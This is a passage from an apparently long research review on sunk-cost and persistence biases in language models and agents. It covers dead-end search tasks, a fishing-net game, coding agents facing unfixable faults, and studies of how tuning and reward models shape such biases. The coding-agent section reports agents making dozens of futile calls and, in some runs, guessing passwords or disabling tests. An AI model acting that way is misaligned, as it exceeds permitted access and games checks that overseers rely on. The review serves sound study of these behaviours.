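Every drop except MiniMax's is statistically significant, but most are small. GPT-5.6 Luna's drop is 7 worlds out of 197. The measure may miss milder effects, because an agent that wastes eight calls on the committee and then switches counts the same as one that switches at once.

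### Whose work it was

The usual explanation of Staw's result is that people persist partly to justify their own earlier decisions. If agents did the same, they should persist more with their own work than with someone else's. Xiao and Yu tested this by rewriting the history as notes, one line per step, and placing them before the question. They introduced the notes either as the agent's own work so far or as a previous assistant's notes.

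None of the ten models showed a detectable difference between how often it switched after its own work and after another assistant's. The ten included Fable 5, which could take part because the notes contained no fabricated tool records. For eight models, the results ruled out a difference of more than 5 points in either direction. Qwen3-Next came closest to showing one, but it switched 8 points less often after another assistant's work, the opposite of what self-justification would predict.

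This counts against the idea that agents persist to defend their own record, but the test may have had little room to find an effect. For Opus 5, Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, the difference was exactly zero, with the same margin of error as in the comparisons where every run switched. These models therefore probably switched in every run, regardless of who had supposedly done the work. If so, Opus 5 always abandoned the dead end when it read about it in notes, but failed to in 15% of runs when the same kind of work appeared as its own tool calls, so the form of the record may matter more than who is said to have done the work.

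The manipulation was also a weak test of responsibility because the agents, unlike Staw's students, had made no choice and only read a sentence attributing some searches to them.

### Other reasons to stay on the path

The dead-end and neutral histories contain the same number of steps, but only the dead-end history has steps invested in the committee. The histories also give the agent different information, so the prospects of staying on the path are not equal and the comparison does not isolate a sunk-cost effect.

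In Xiao and Yu's printed example, the dead-end history consists of searches and the titles they returned, with no statement that the path has failed. An agent reading it sees a half-finished lead that ends at an organisation, which is the type of answer required. Following that lead may be a reasonable guess rather than loyalty to past effort. However, the first page of results also lists the document about the delegation, so an agent that looked back could have found the right lead.

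The prompt also steers the agent in this direction. After the ten steps, the agent gets a message with the instruction to continue from where it left off and then answer, so an obedient agent will keep looking into the committee. After a neutral history, the same instruction would not lead the agent toward a rival route.

Copying is another possible explanation, because ten searches about the committee and its members make an eleventh more probable. Copying the form of the record can't fully explain the result, because the neutral history has the same form and Qwen3-Next still switched 87% of the time after it. Copying the subject of the searches could explain much more.

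If an agent responded to the amount it had invested, switching should fall steadily as the dead end grows from 2 to 10 steps. For Qwen3-Next, switching had already dropped sharply after two steps, while for the other models it fell slightly or not at all over the whole range. A sharp early drop fits better with an agent following a misleading lead or copying a pattern than with an attachment that grows with effort. However, a longer dead-end history contains more information as well as more effort, so changing its length doesn't isolate the effect of effort.

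### When agents did the work themselves

Xiao and Yu also ran a version with no fabricated steps. They rigged the agent's first five searches to favour dead-end documents, so that the agent followed a wrong path on its own, and then let the search tool work normally. The five searches counted towards the 12 calls.

Many runs never reached a sixth search, either because the agent had already answered or because it had used up its calls reading documents. Only 12.5% of Qwen3-Next's runs got that far, compared with 99.5% of Opus 5's. Among the runs that did, MiniMax switched in 99.4%, Haiku 4.5 in 48.7% and the other eight models in 77% to 96%.

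Qwen3-Next seemed by far the least likely model to switch in the main experiment, yet it switched in 24 of the 25 runs that reached a normal search. This may be attrition bias, as in the waiting tasks, because an agent that keeps searching after five poor pages is one that is still unsatisfied. The result also suggests another reading of the 23.5%, because an agent that accepts Meridian Analytics and stops searching counts as failing to switch, even though sunk-cost reasoning would lead it to invest more effort, not stop.

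The comparison is clearest for Opus 5 because nearly all its runs reached a normal search. It failed to switch in 15% of those runs, the same share as after the fabricated history. At least for this model, the fabricated history seems to have been a fair substitute for real work.

Xiao and Yu report how often agents switched in these experiments, but not how often their final answers were right. Staying on the path probably lowers accuracy, since Sonnet 4.6 never answered correctly when they gave it only the dead-end documents. But switching doesn't guarantee a correct answer, because the agent must still connect four documents. Accuracy didn't improve with search behaviour in another of their experiments, in which the user suggested a wrong answer. When they instructed MiniMax to look for evidence against its leading hypothesis, it opened such evidence in 7 percentage points more of its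 runs, but its accuracy fell by 10.5 points.

### Settling early

If agents often settle on an answer after a few steps, the problem begins before they have done much work. Mehta and Datta (2026), in *When Agents Commit Too Soon*, looked for signs of early commitment inside the model. They ran Llama 3.1 70B ten times on each of 100 questions that it had to answer using search tools. At the fourth step they recorded its hidden state, the numbers that represent its internal activity, and measured how similar the states were across the ten runs of each question.

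When runs on the same question had more similar hidden states, their lengths varied less (correlation −0.35). Mehta and Datta call this similarity representational commitment, but it may mostly reflect the runs having read the same documents. Overlap in the retrieved text predicted the variation better (−0.63), and once the researchers accounted for it, the hidden states did not improve the prediction. The association also disappeared on the harder half of the questions.

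The measure also can't identify premature commitment. Average similarity was 0.90 for questions the agent usually got right and 0.93 for questions on which it kept giving the same wrong answer, and the two groups overlapped. Mehta and Datta never observed an agent ignoring evidence against its answer, so their results show how stable its behaviour was, but not whether it should have changed.

They then added an instruction after the third step telling the agent to commit to a reasoning strategy. Run lengths varied 28% less than when they added irrelevant text of the same length. The reduction compared with the ordinary agent was smaller and not statistically significant. Accuracy was 90.8% with the instruction and 92.3% for the ordinary agent.

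None of this depends on how much the agent has spent. It fits the view that what is in an agent's context steers its next steps, which plausibly also explains the dead-end results.

### Filling fishing nets

A game with explicit losses comes closer to testing whether an agent persists for too long. In *Language Model Goal Selection Differs from Humans' in a Self-Directed Learning Task*, Molinaro, August and colleagues (2026) adapted a game that Holton and colleagues had published in 2024 with results from human players. The player earns a point by filling a fishing net with one kind of animal (crab, octopus or fish). Each turn offers a different amount of each. Taking the same animal again adds to the net, while taking another empties the net and restarts it with the new offer. The offers drift and sometimes jump, so abandoning a partly filled net is often the better choice.

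The animals already in the net reduce the work that remains, so they are not simply a sunk cost. Suppose the net holds 30 animals when full and already contains 12 crabs. If crabs arrive 2 at a time and octopuses 6 at a time, finishing the crabs takes 9 turns and starting again with octopuses takes 5, so the player should switch. With 24 crabs in the net, finishing takes 3 turns and the player should stay.

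At each turn, a program calculates how much better or worse it would be to abandon the net. The indifference point is the advantage of abandoning at which a player is equally likely to keep the net or abandon it. An ideal player's indifference point is 0, and a positive one means the player persists too long. Molinaro and colleagues ran each of five models 40 times. The developers of one model, Centaur, had trained it further on the results of psychology experiments.

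| Player | Indifference point | Nets filled | Chose the best alternative when switching |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 3.17 | 38.6 | 95% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 2.49 | 39.0 | 97% |
| Qwen3 32B | 2.67 | 34.1 | 90% |
| GPT-5 | 4.55 | 36.7 | 94% |
| Centaur | −1.68 | 20.1 | 82% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | too few switches to calculate | fewer than people | too few switches to calculate |

Gemini 2.5 Pro and Qwen3 32B persisted about as much as people did. GPT-5 persisted more, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 hardly ever gave up, changing animals in only 10 of its 40 runs and only once in each. Centaur gave up too readily, although its developers built it to behave like a person.

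Models and people can show similar persistence for different reasons. Qwen3 32B filled fewer nets than people and chose worse alternatives after switching, so Molinaro and colleagues think its human-like score may come from generally weak play. Gemini 2.5 Pro resembled people on all three measures, but it may have learned from Holton's public data during training.

Sonnet 4.5 may stay with a half-full net simply because it tends to repeat its choices, rather than because of sunk costs. In the researchers' main experiment, players choose a potion on each turn and guess its recipe, and switching potions loses no progress. Sonnet 4.5 chose the same potion as on the previous turn 93% of the time, though it guessed correctly on only 7% of turns. People repeated their choice 54% of the time. Repetition can't explain every score, because Qwen3 32B repeated its potions just as often and still abandoned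 nets about as readily as people.

The fishing game therefore shows that some models persist longer than the expected future gains justify, which the dead-end histories could not show. It doesn't establish that they persist because of the animals already caught. The models tested are also more than a year old, and Molinaro and colleagues set GPT-5 to use as little reasoning as possible.

### Coding agents that cannot finish

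Persistence is more wasteful when an agent works on real software and nothing it does can succeed. Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Knowing When to Stop*, took 102 repair tasks from ten Python projects and introduced faults into the agent's working environment. In one case, the source code is in a folder that the agent has no permission to change. Once the agent has seen its edit fail and checked who owns the folder, it has enough evidence to know it needs outside help. The researchers wrote rules to mark the point in each run at which the agent has this evidence, and allowed the agent 80 steps in all.

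In the runs where only outside help could remove the fault, agents collected enough evidence 98.6% of the time, after about 7.5 steps on average. They then made another 39 tool calls on average, and a third of the runs used up the whole allowance. The agents could have stopped honestly at any time, because the submission tool let them report that their work was unverified.

Chen and colleagues then repeated the runs with an extra tool for handing the task to a person, and instructions on when to use it.

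| Model | Calls after sufficient evidence, without the extra tool | Runs that hit the limit, without the extra tool | Runs that hit the limit, with the extra tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.5 | 67.9 | 87.1% | 13.8% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 66.0 | 90.4% | 25.8% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 59.5 | 48.8% | 12.2% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 56.2 | 40.5% | 0.5% |
| Qwen3-Coder 480B | 21.9 | 0.6% | 0.4% |
| Qwen3-Coder 30B | 14.6 | 0.6% | 0.0% |
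| GPT-5.6 Sol | 11.1 | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 10.5 | 0.0% | 0.0% |

The extra tool also made agents less likely to try something unsafe, such as guessing passwords or disabling tests, after collecting the evidence. The share of runs in which they did so fell from 3.9% to 0.7%. But the tool also led agents to hand over the task too early in ten runs where the fault would have cleared after two failed calls. GPT-5.6 Terra was the agent in nine of those runs.

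Most of the extra calls look like mistakes under Shaikh's rule, since b is close to zero and help is available. But sunk costs are unlikely to have caused them, because the agents had taken only seven or eight steps when the evidence was complete, and then continued for much longer than that. Offering a clear way to stop also removed most of the problem, even though past effort was unchanged. Chen and colleagues blame training that rewards agents for completing tasks, but they did not vary the training.

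Agents that persist equally long may also do so for different reasons. In one condition, the whole environment stopped responding early in the run, and Kimi K2.5 and Haiku 4.5 each made more than 70 further calls. Of these, 79% of Kimi's calls exactly repeated one it had already made since the evidence became complete, compared with 6% of Haiku's. With the extra tool, Haiku made only 3 calls before stopping, whereas Kimi still made 45 and repeated itself as much as before. Haiku seems to have continued because it lacked an acceptable way to stop, while Kimi's behaviour looks more like copying from its own context.

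Chen and colleagues tested two conditions that differ in the agent's past effort, though they did not set out to vary it. In one, the environment failed after the agent's first successful command, and in the other only after the agent had edited the code. Without the extra tool, agents submitted their work and reported it as unverified in 74.5% of runs with an early failure and 78.8% of runs with a late one. If completed work made agents less willing to give up a task, they should have done this less often after late failures. The comparison is rough, because an agent that has saved an edit also has something to submit.

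## Experiments on pretraining and instruction tuning

Chen and colleagues blamed training for their agents' persistence but did not vary the training. Other researchers have looked for the source of decision biases more broadly by comparing models before and after a stage of training, or by changing only one stage. One of these experiments included escalation of commitment.

### Base models that look unbiased

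Itzhak, Stanovsky and colleagues (2023), in *Instructed to Bias*, compared base models with their tuned versions on three human biases:

- The certainty effect is an excessive preference for a sure thing. Someone may prefer a 20% chance of 4,000 dollars to a 25% chance of 3,000, but switch to the 3,000 when both chances are four times higher, which makes the smaller prize certain.
- Belief bias means accepting an argument because its conclusion is believable, or rejecting it because it isn't, regardless of whether the conclusion follows.
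- The decoy effect, which BIT's magazine question also tested, makes an option more attractive by adding a clearly worse version of it.

A positive bias score in the table means that the model leans the way people do.

| Model | Training | Certainty | Belief, valid arguments | Belief, invalid arguments | Decoy favouring expensive item | Decoy favouring cheap item |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | Base | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.04 | −0.15 | −0.17 |
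| text-davinci-002 | Instruction tuning | 0.24 | 0.19 | 0.55 | −0.13 | −0.08 |
| text-davinci-003 | Instruction and preference tuning | 0.67 | 0.21 | 0.65 | −0.02 | 0.08 |
| T5 | Base | 0.09 | −0.03 | 0.03 | 0.02 | −0.15 |
| Flan-T5 | Instruction tuning | 0.17 | 0.50 | 0.39 | −0.18 | 0.20 |
| Mistral 7B | Base | 0.03 | 0.01 | 0.05 | 0.03 | −0.05 |
| Mistral 7B Instruct | Instruction tuning | 0.29 | 0.26 | 0.31 | 0.24 | −0.03 |

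The certainty and belief scores rose with tuning in all three families, though two of the rises were not statistically significant. The decoy scores were mixed. Itzhak and colleagues concluded that tuning introduces or amplifies such biases. There was also contrary evidence at the time. *The Long Road to the Same Answer* (2026) cites work by Hagendorff and colleagues in which the intuitive errors of earlier GPT models weakened or vanished in ChatGPT.

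The base models may have scored low because they chose options by position. GPT-3 nearly always picked the last option. The researchers presented the options in every order, so with two options the target comes last half of the time. The certainty test has two options in both versions, so a model that always picks the last one would score 0.50 − 0.50, or zero. The decoy test adds a third option to one version, where the target comes last only a third of the time, so the same model would score 0.33 − 0.50, or −0.17. GPT-3 scored 0.00 on certainty and −0.15 and −0.17 on the decoys. These scores show that it ignored the content of the questions, so they aren't evidence that it reasoned well.

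The researchers also scored the two kinds of model differently. They read a tuned model's answer from the text it wrote, but base models tended to reply with more questions, so for those they compared the probabilities of the possible answers. In a further test, they added a few unrelated choices to the prompt, such as a white shirt or a black one, to show the models the expected format. Base Mistral's certainty score then rose from 0.03 to 0.31, about the same as the tuned version's score without examples. The other base models' scores stayed low. Tuned Mistral's score also rose with examples, so tuning may still have added something.

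Gupta, Zhang and Jin (2026), in *Many Biases, One Circuit*, found the same problem in newer models. They measured how often a model gives up a correct answer when the prompt contains a cue towards a wrong one, such as a user's remark that the answer is probably B. In the chat format, four of the six base models hardly ever answered correctly, so they had few correct answers to give up, and tuning seemed to make four of the six models more suggestible. When the base and tuned versions both got the questions as plain text, this increase disappeared or reversed in three of those four. In plain text, tuning made four of the six models significantly less suggestible and one, OLMo-2, more so (from 33% to 43%).

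Gupta and colleagues then tuned the base version of Llama 3.1 8B on about 200 ordinary assistant conversations without cues. This was enough for it to follow cues in chat format as often as a model tuned on 939,000 examples. They also traced the behaviour to a few attention heads, the components that determine which earlier words a model draws on. Resetting eight heads reversed 69% to 92% of the switched answers in three tuned models. Copying the base model's weights for such heads into a tuned model barely changed how often it followed cues. Tuning therefore seems to have led the model to use the mechanism in chat format, and probably did not build it in those weights.

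A base model that shows no sunk-cost effect may have failed to follow the story. A fair comparison with its instruction-tuned version needs a format that both can handle, and some evidence that the base model responds to relevant facts, such as the cost of finishing.

### Swapping the instruction data

Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky (2025), in *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning*, largely avoided this problem by comparing tuned models with each other. In what they call cross-tuning, they tuned two pretrained models, OLMo-7B and T5-11B, each on its own usual instruction data and on the other's. OLMo's usual data, Tulu-2, consists of conversations between a user and an assistant. T5's usual data, Flan, consists of single questions and answers from more than 1,000 language tasks. If the instruction data determines a model's biases, the two models tuned on Tulu-2 should have similar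 biases, whereas if pretraining determines them, the two versions of OLMo should be similar.

They repeated each of the four combinations with three random seeds, which change the order of the examples and the starting values of the newly added parameters. They scored the resulting twelve models on 32 biases, 30 of them from the benchmark by Malberg and colleagues. The seed alone could change a score a great deal. Three runs of OLMo on Tulu-2 scored −0.53, −0.44 and 0.27 on status-quo bias, the preference for leaving things as they are. A researcher who compares one tuned model with another can therefore mistake chance for an effect of the data.

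To compare whole patterns, the researchers wrote each model's 32 scores as a list, its *bias vector*, and treated the list as the coordinates of a point. Models with similar biases lie close together. The *silhouette score* measures how well a proposed grouping fits these points. For one model, let a be its average distance to the others in its group and b its average distance to those in the other group. Its score is

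s = (b − a) / max(a, b),

and the silhouette score is the average over all models. It is close to 1 when the groups are tight and far apart, close to 0 when they overlap, and negative when models lie nearer to the wrong group.

Grouping the models by pretraining scored 0.104, and grouping them by instruction data scored 0.028. Both scores are low, but the grouping by pretraining was significantly better than chance, while the grouping by instruction data was not. Random groupings averaged 0.014. Models with the same pretraining were on average 1.18 apart, about 11% closer than models with different pretraining, which were 1.33 apart. Models with the same instruction data were about 4% closer than models with different instruction data.

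The gap between pretraining and instruction data narrowed when the researchers used a separate score for each of 200 scenarios instead of one average per bias. The values were 0.066 for pretraining and 0.034 for instruction data, and both were significant. By this measure, instruction data also had an effect, about half as strong as that of pretraining.

Belief bias on valid arguments is the clearest single case. All six models built on OLMo had negative scores and all six built on T5 had positive ones, regardless of the tuning data. Yet both base models scored close to zero (0.04 and −0.03). This suggests that pretraining can leave a tendency that becomes visible only after tuning, which would also explain the results of *Instructed to Bias*.

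As a check, the researchers scored six models that other teams had made from Llama2-7B and Mistral-7B, using either Tulu-2 or ShareGPT as instruction data. Grouping the models by pretraining gave a score of 0.096, and grouping them by instruction data gave 0.014. The pattern is the same, but six models are too few to establish it statistically. There are only ten ways to divide six models into two groups of three, so a random grouping would match the true one a tenth of the time, even if the true one scored highest.

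### The scores for escalation of commitment

The 32 biases include escalation of commitment, with these results:

| Pretrained model | Instruction data | Three runs | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-7B | Tulu-2 | 0.05, 0.09, 0.04 | 0.06 |
| OLMo-7B | Flan | 0.00, −0.01, 0.00 | 0.00 |
| T5-11B | Flan | −0.03, 0.11, 0.03 | 0.04 |
| T5-11B | Tulu-2 | 0.00, 0.00, 0.03 | 0.01 |

Itzhak and colleagues treat any score between −0.088 and 0.088 as indistinguishable from zero, and all four means fall in that range. The threshold is cautious because it assumes the widest possible spread of answers, so a small real effect could fall below it. Still, these scores don't show the pattern that the study found overall. The average is about 0.03 for both the OLMo and T5 groups, so a model's pretraining doesn't help predict its score. Framing scores, by contrast, averaged 0.50 for the models built on OLMo and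 0.12 for those built on T5. Biases like framing account for the difference between the two groups, and escalation of commitment adds almost nothing to it.

The study is thus evidence about where a model's general pattern of biases comes from, but it provides almost no evidence about the origin of escalation of commitment, and even less about sunk costs, which the benchmark doesn't test. Some of the zeros may also come from weak models giving the same answer to both versions. After tuning, the twelve models answered only 45% to 51% of the questions correctly on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge.

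### Two models and partial tuning

In this experiment, "pretraining" covers the differences between OLMo and T5 in size and architecture as well as training text. T5 processes the question in one part of the network and writes the answer with another, while OLMo handles both as one continuous text. Any of these differences could have caused the gap between the two groups. Llama2-7B and Mistral-7B are much more alike in design, so the check on them makes architecture a less likely explanation, but it can't isolate the effect of the training text either.

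The tuning was also partial, which probably exaggerated the relative influence of pretraining. To save computing power, the researchers cut Flan from 15 million examples to 350,000 and used LoRA, which freezes the original parameters and trains a smaller set of added ones. They checked that this recovered at least 85% of full tuning's improvement in general knowledge, but it recovered much less of the biases. The original Flan-T5 scored 0.86 on status-quo bias and 0.90 on in-group bias (favouring members of one's own group), whereas the three partially tuned versions averaged 0.19 on both. If full tuning moves some biases this much further, an experiment with lighter tuning will understate the effect of instruction data.

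The twelve models in the study are all small and several generations old. None had preference tuning or the long training on checkable tasks that newer models receive.

### Chat tuning and moral advice

*Large language models show amplified cognitive biases in moral decision-making* (Cheung, Maier and Lieder, 2025) seems to point in the opposite direction. The researchers gave 22 dilemmas to four chat models and to 285 people from a representative US sample. Thirteen were moral dilemmas, such as whether to report wrongdoing at work, and nine set self-interest against the common good, such as whether to save water in a drought.

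The models had a strong omission bias, meaning they preferred doing nothing to acting. 404 Media's *Fine-Tuning LLMs For ‘Good’ Behavior Makes Them More Likely To Say No* reports that, on questions about helping others, people chose the altruistic option about half of the time, whether or not it required action. The models also chose it about half of the time when it required action, but 99.25% of the time when it meant changing nothing. They also tended to answer "no". When the researchers asked about a deed and then about not doing it, people's answers differed by 4.6 percentage points on average, and the models' by 9.8 to 33.7 points.

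Two further studies repeated these results, one with reworded dilemmas and 474 new participants, and the other with everyday conflicts from a Reddit forum. *New research reveals hidden biases in AI's moral advice* (Dolan, 2025) describes the last study, in which Cheung and colleagues compared three versions of Llama 3.1. The version tuned for chat had strong omission and yes–no biases. The base model had neither, nor did Centaur, the model that gave up its fishing nets too readily. The researchers attribute these biases to tuning towards what the company and its users consider good chatbot behaviour.

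The base model's lack of bias raises the same doubt as before, since a model that barely follows a dilemma can't show a preference for inaction. Centaur partly addresses this doubt because it can follow such questions. But its developers trained it on human choices, and people have almost no yes–no bias, so that training could have removed a bias already in the base model. The comparison also treats everything after pretraining as one step, so it can't separate the effects of instruction tuning from those of preference tuning.

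Cheung and colleagues' finding, if correct, is compatible with the cross-tuning result because the two experiments make different comparisons. Cross-tuning tests whether it matters which of two instruction collections a model receives, so it can't detect an effect that both collections share. Suppose one pretrained model starts with a bias score of 0 and another with 0.3, and either collection adds 0.4. The tuned models then score 0.4 and 0.7, whichever collection they receive. The scores group perfectly by pretrained model, even though tuning added all of the first score and more than half of the second. Cheung and colleagues compared a tuned model with an untuned one, which would reveal a shared effect.

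The practical advice does conflict. Itzhak and colleagues suggest that reducing bias may require changing pretraining rather than the later tuning. That doesn't follow from their experiment if tuning itself adds a large bias, whichever instruction dataset developers use.

A preference for "no" could also distort a test of sunk costs. A model with this habit would tend to stop a failing project when asked whether to spend the last million on it, but continue when asked whether to cancel it. A paired test uses the same question for both versions, so the habit alone doesn't create a bias score, but it can hide a bias by making nearly all the answers the same.

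### Following a bias from checkpoint to checkpoint

Some developers publish checkpoints, which are copies of a model saved at intervals during training. Researchers can use them to see when a bias appears, instead of comparing only the beginning and end of training.

The largest such study, *Tracing LLM Bias across Training* (Yahia, Zhou and colleagues, 2026), concerns social stereotypes. It examined more than 780 checkpoints by comparing the probabilities that a model gives to two sentences, such as one that calls the people of a country lazy and one that calls them diligent. This method works on base models because the model doesn't have to answer a question. In OLMo 2 1B, the preference for stereotypes rose most sharply during the first 7% of pretraining, and the overall score stayed roughly level through all the later stages. The preference was stronger for pairs of words that occur together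 more often in the training text.

Yahia and colleagues also compared 25 models that differed only in their pretraining data. The effects were hard to predict. Leaving out Reddit brought gender scores closer to neutral, but moved race scores up on one test and down on another. On one measure, models trained on two different collections scored 61.0% and 61.9%, but a model trained on a mixture of one quarter the first and three quarters the second scored 63.5%. Changing only the random seed could shift the score for stereotypes about physical appearance by 19 points. Removing stories about people who honour sunk costs might therefore not have the intended effect, and comparing one model trained with the stories to one trained without them would prove little.

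Findings about stereotypes may not apply to sunk costs, though. A stereotype can be a simple association between words, which a model picks up as it learns to write fluently. To show a sunk-cost effect, a model has to connect a sum mentioned early in a story with a decision at the end, and that ability may develop later. Testing early checkpoints for it would be difficult because they often fail to give any valid answer. Yahia and colleagues had this problem with a question-and-answer test of stereotypes, even with five examples in the prompt.

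Comparisons of checkpoints have also shown large changes in decisions after pretraining. In *Mind the (DH) Gap!*, Ge, Zhang and Vorobeychik (2026) gave 20 models choices between gambles. Leading models trained for mathematical reasoning chose much like a player who always takes the higher average payoff (correlations of 0.86 to 1), whether the prompt described the gambles as gains or losses made little difference to them. Leading conversational models had correlations below 0.5 and were sensitive to the wording. The reasoning and conversational versions of Olmo 3 7B share the same pretraining, so pretraining can't explain why they choose differently. Ge and colleagues found no consistent effect of preference tuning or of the final reinforcement learning at the checkpoints they tested, and suggest that the difference arises in instruction tuning. They used only three basic pairs of gambles,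 but their result limits how far the conclusion from cross-tuning can be generalized. Tulu-2 and Flan may be too similar for swapping them to change how a model decides, while training on many worked examples of careful reasoning may be different enough to do so.

*Measuring the Assistant's Harmlessness Preferences on the User Turn* (2026) tracks a different behaviour, a bias towards harmless options, in OLMo 3.1 32B Instruct. The bias stays flat from the base model through instruction tuning, then jumps at preference tuning, when developers train the model on pairs of better and worse chat responses. A related reasoning model goes through the same stages without the jump. Its preference pairs differ in the quality of reasoning instead of the conduct of an assistant, so the content of the comparisons seems to matter more than the training method.

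Instruction tuning can also reduce errors if developers design it to. *Training Language Models To Be Coherent Decision-Makers* (2026) reports that further tuning on decision problems lowered the error rates of six recent models from the Gemma 4 and Qwen3.5 families. Three of them learned to reason before answering, and then misapplied the stated payoffs in fewer than 2% of problems of a familiar kind. The skill these three models learned least well was recognising a new payoff structure. A model that has learned to ignore past spending on company projects may therefore still count it when the same structure appears in a decision about half-finished software.

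## Experiments on preference data and reward models

Raters can pass on their own sunk-cost reasoning through preference tuning only if three claims are true:

- Raters prefer answers that treat past spending as a reason to continue.
- Reward models learn that preference from the raters' choices.
- Models tuned against those reward models then act on it.

Horter and colleagues tested the claims about reward models and tuned models together, for a mixture of human biases. They constructed the labels themselves, so they did not test the claim about raters. Other researchers have measured what real raters and reward models favour, including lists, jargon, flattery and familiar wording, but none measured how either scores sunk-cost reasoning.

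### Training on deliberately biased labels

Most of the experiment uses the benchmark by Malberg and colleagues, without its questions about stereotypes. The remaining 29,000 questions cover 29 biases, including escalation of commitment but not the sunk-cost fallacy. Horter and colleagues also use BRU, a set of 205 multiple-choice questions from *Balancing Rigor and Utility* by Zhong, Wang and colleagues (2024). BRU covers eight biases, and 15 of its questions concern the sunk-cost fallacy.

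The researchers reduced every question to two options, one correct and one biased. They entered each training question four times, with the biased option winning three comparisons and the correct option winning one. No human raters took part, and the labels simulate raters who make the expected mistake three times in four on every kind of question.

The researchers trained a reward model on these comparisons and then tuned Mistral 7B against it. On 2,900 new questions from the larger benchmark, the model tuned on biased labels chose the correct option over the biased one 1.8% of the time. The untuned model chose correctly 42.4% of the time, and a model tuned on evenly split labels did so 47.9% of the time. Guessing would give about 50%, so the untuned model showed no skill at avoiding these biases.

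The formulas for preference tuning predict such a collapse. If the biased option wins 75% of comparisons, its fitted reward is ln 3, or 1.10, higher than that of the correct option. The researchers set the penalty for drifting, β, to only 0.04, so the exact optimum would multiply the odds of the biased option by exp(1.10 / 0.04), or more than 800 billion. With the same penalty, if raters preferred a biased answer in just 55% of comparisons, tuning would raise its share from 10% to 94%, compared with 45% when β is 0.1. The collapse therefore comes from both the small penalty and the lopsided labels. Labels with five biased choices to one correct choice also gave 1.8%. The researchers report no results for fixed ratios between even and three to one, the range that contains most of the biases others have measured in real preference data.

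The experiment shows that a reward model can learn a mistake that most labels share, and that a tuned model can then make the same mistake. But the learning task was easy because all the questions about a given bias shared one pair of templates, and the new questions therefore closely resembled the training questions. The model also had to reply with only a letter, whereas raters usually compare written answers that give reasons.

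These experiments reveal little about sunk costs in particular. BRU's test set has only 21 questions for all eight biases, so one or two of them concern sunk costs. About 100 of the 2,900 test questions from the larger benchmark probably concern escalation of commitment. Horter and colleagues show the results for each bias in appendix heat maps, but they don't discuss sunk costs or escalation of commitment separately in the text.

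Questions about escalation of commitment also fit this design poorly. The bias is the difference between a model's answers about its own decision and about somebody else's, so a single answer, such as 60%, is neither right nor wrong on its own. Horter and colleagues used the benchmark's metric to label the least biased option as correct and the most biased as the error. A model could learn to prefer one end of the scale without learning anything about responsibility for past decisions.

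### Giving less weight to suspect comparisons

The remedy that Horter and colleagues propose keeps all the comparisons but gives less weight to those that probably reflect a bias. A second language model acts as a judge. It looks at the question, the two answers and the rater's choice, and estimates the probability D that the choice reflects a cognitive bias. The weight of the comparison is

w = 1 / (1 + exp(−k(θ − D))),

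where θ is a threshold and k controls how sharply the weight falls around it. The researchers call this weight β, but it is not the penalty for drifting. For the larger benchmark they set θ to 0.4 and k to 30. A comparison with D at 0.3 then gets a weight of 0.95, and one with D at 0.5 gets 0.05.

When fitting the reward model, the researchers multiply the difference between the two answers' scores by the comparison's weight, w, so a low-weight comparison has little influence on the scores.

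Suppose the judge gives D = 0.5 when the biased option wins and D = 0.3 when the correct option wins. The three comparisons won by the biased option have a combined weight of 0.14, and the single comparison won by the correct option has a weight of 0.95. The best-fitting score for the correct option is then about 2.6 higher than the score for the biased one, whereas without the weights it would be 1.1 lower.

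The table gives the share of correct answers on the larger benchmark after tuning.

| Biased labels for each correct label | Ordinary reward model | With the remedy |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 47.9% | 82.7% |
| 3 | 1.8% | 67.6% |
| 5 | 1.8% | 53.5% |

In every row, the model tuned with the remedy scored higher than the untuned model's 42.4%. Giving all comparisons the same lower weight, or random weights, did not prevent the collapse. The remedy also raised the score of a second model, Qwen3 8B, from 45.8% before tuning to 60.0%. It did not significantly change Mistral's score on TruthfulQA, which the researchers used to check for damage to other abilities.

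The weight depends on the answer the rater chose, not just on whether the question invites a bias. A rule that discounted every tempting question would discard especially useful information from raters who resisted the mistake. When the researchers tried such a rule on BRU, the tuned model got 9.4% right, no better than the 9.9% without any remedy. Weighting by the chosen answer gave 54.6% in that comparison and 49.2% in the main BRU results. The 49.2% is 8.3 points above the untuned model's score, but the difference is not statistically significant with 21 questions.

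The remedy may work mainly by replacing the raters' opinions with the judge's. Compared with ordinary tuning, accuracy rose by over 80 points on the 21 biases for which the judge identified the biased answer more than 85% of the time, but by at most 1 point on the four for which it was right less than 55% of the time. A reward model trained on the judge's choices alone might have done as well, but the researchers compared the remedy only with fixed and random weights.

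The judge for the larger benchmark, a version of Mistral 7B, also needed 20 labelled examples of each bias. The researchers reversed its scores where it systematically chose the wrong option, after which it was right on 82.2% of pairs. A developer using the method for sunk costs would therefore need either a better judge or some cases with agreed answers.

A better judge seems to be available. For BRU, the researchers used ChatGPT 5.2 Thinking. When the prompt asked about bias, it identified the more biased answer in 98% of pairs overall and in more than 93% for each of the eight biases, including the sunk-cost fallacy.

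It still might not mark the answer down when asked only which reply is better. Zhong and colleagues found that GPT-4, a much older model, answered 33.2% of the BRU questions correctly with an ordinary prompt and 79.0% when prompted to define the relevant bias and look for it.

### Should a judge overrule the raters?

Horter and colleagues consider the objection that raters have stated what they prefer, so a developer who lets a model discount their choices is being paternalistic. They assume that people have true preferences, which a bias can hide, and that training should aim at those. They reply that they reinterpret choices only where long-running psychological experiments have shown that people choose less rationally. They add that a model should not learn people's effort-saving shortcuts without scrutiny, because its users may accept its advice with little questioning.

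The reply is convincing for errors of logic. In the best-known example, people read a description of a politically active woman named Linda and judge her more likely to be a feminist bank teller than a bank teller. That is impossible, because every feminist bank teller is a bank teller. Raters who understood this would presumably want to change their answer.

Sunk costs are harder because the same choice can be sensible or mistaken. Suppose a student has finished three years of a four-year degree, and a rater prefers the answer that advises completing it. The rater may think that quitting would waste three years, or that a degree is worth one more year of fees. Either reason produces the same label. If the judge assigns a high D whenever an answer mentions the three years, it will discount good advice along with bad. Its accuracy on BRU doesn't address this problem, because BRU's questions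 have an answer key.

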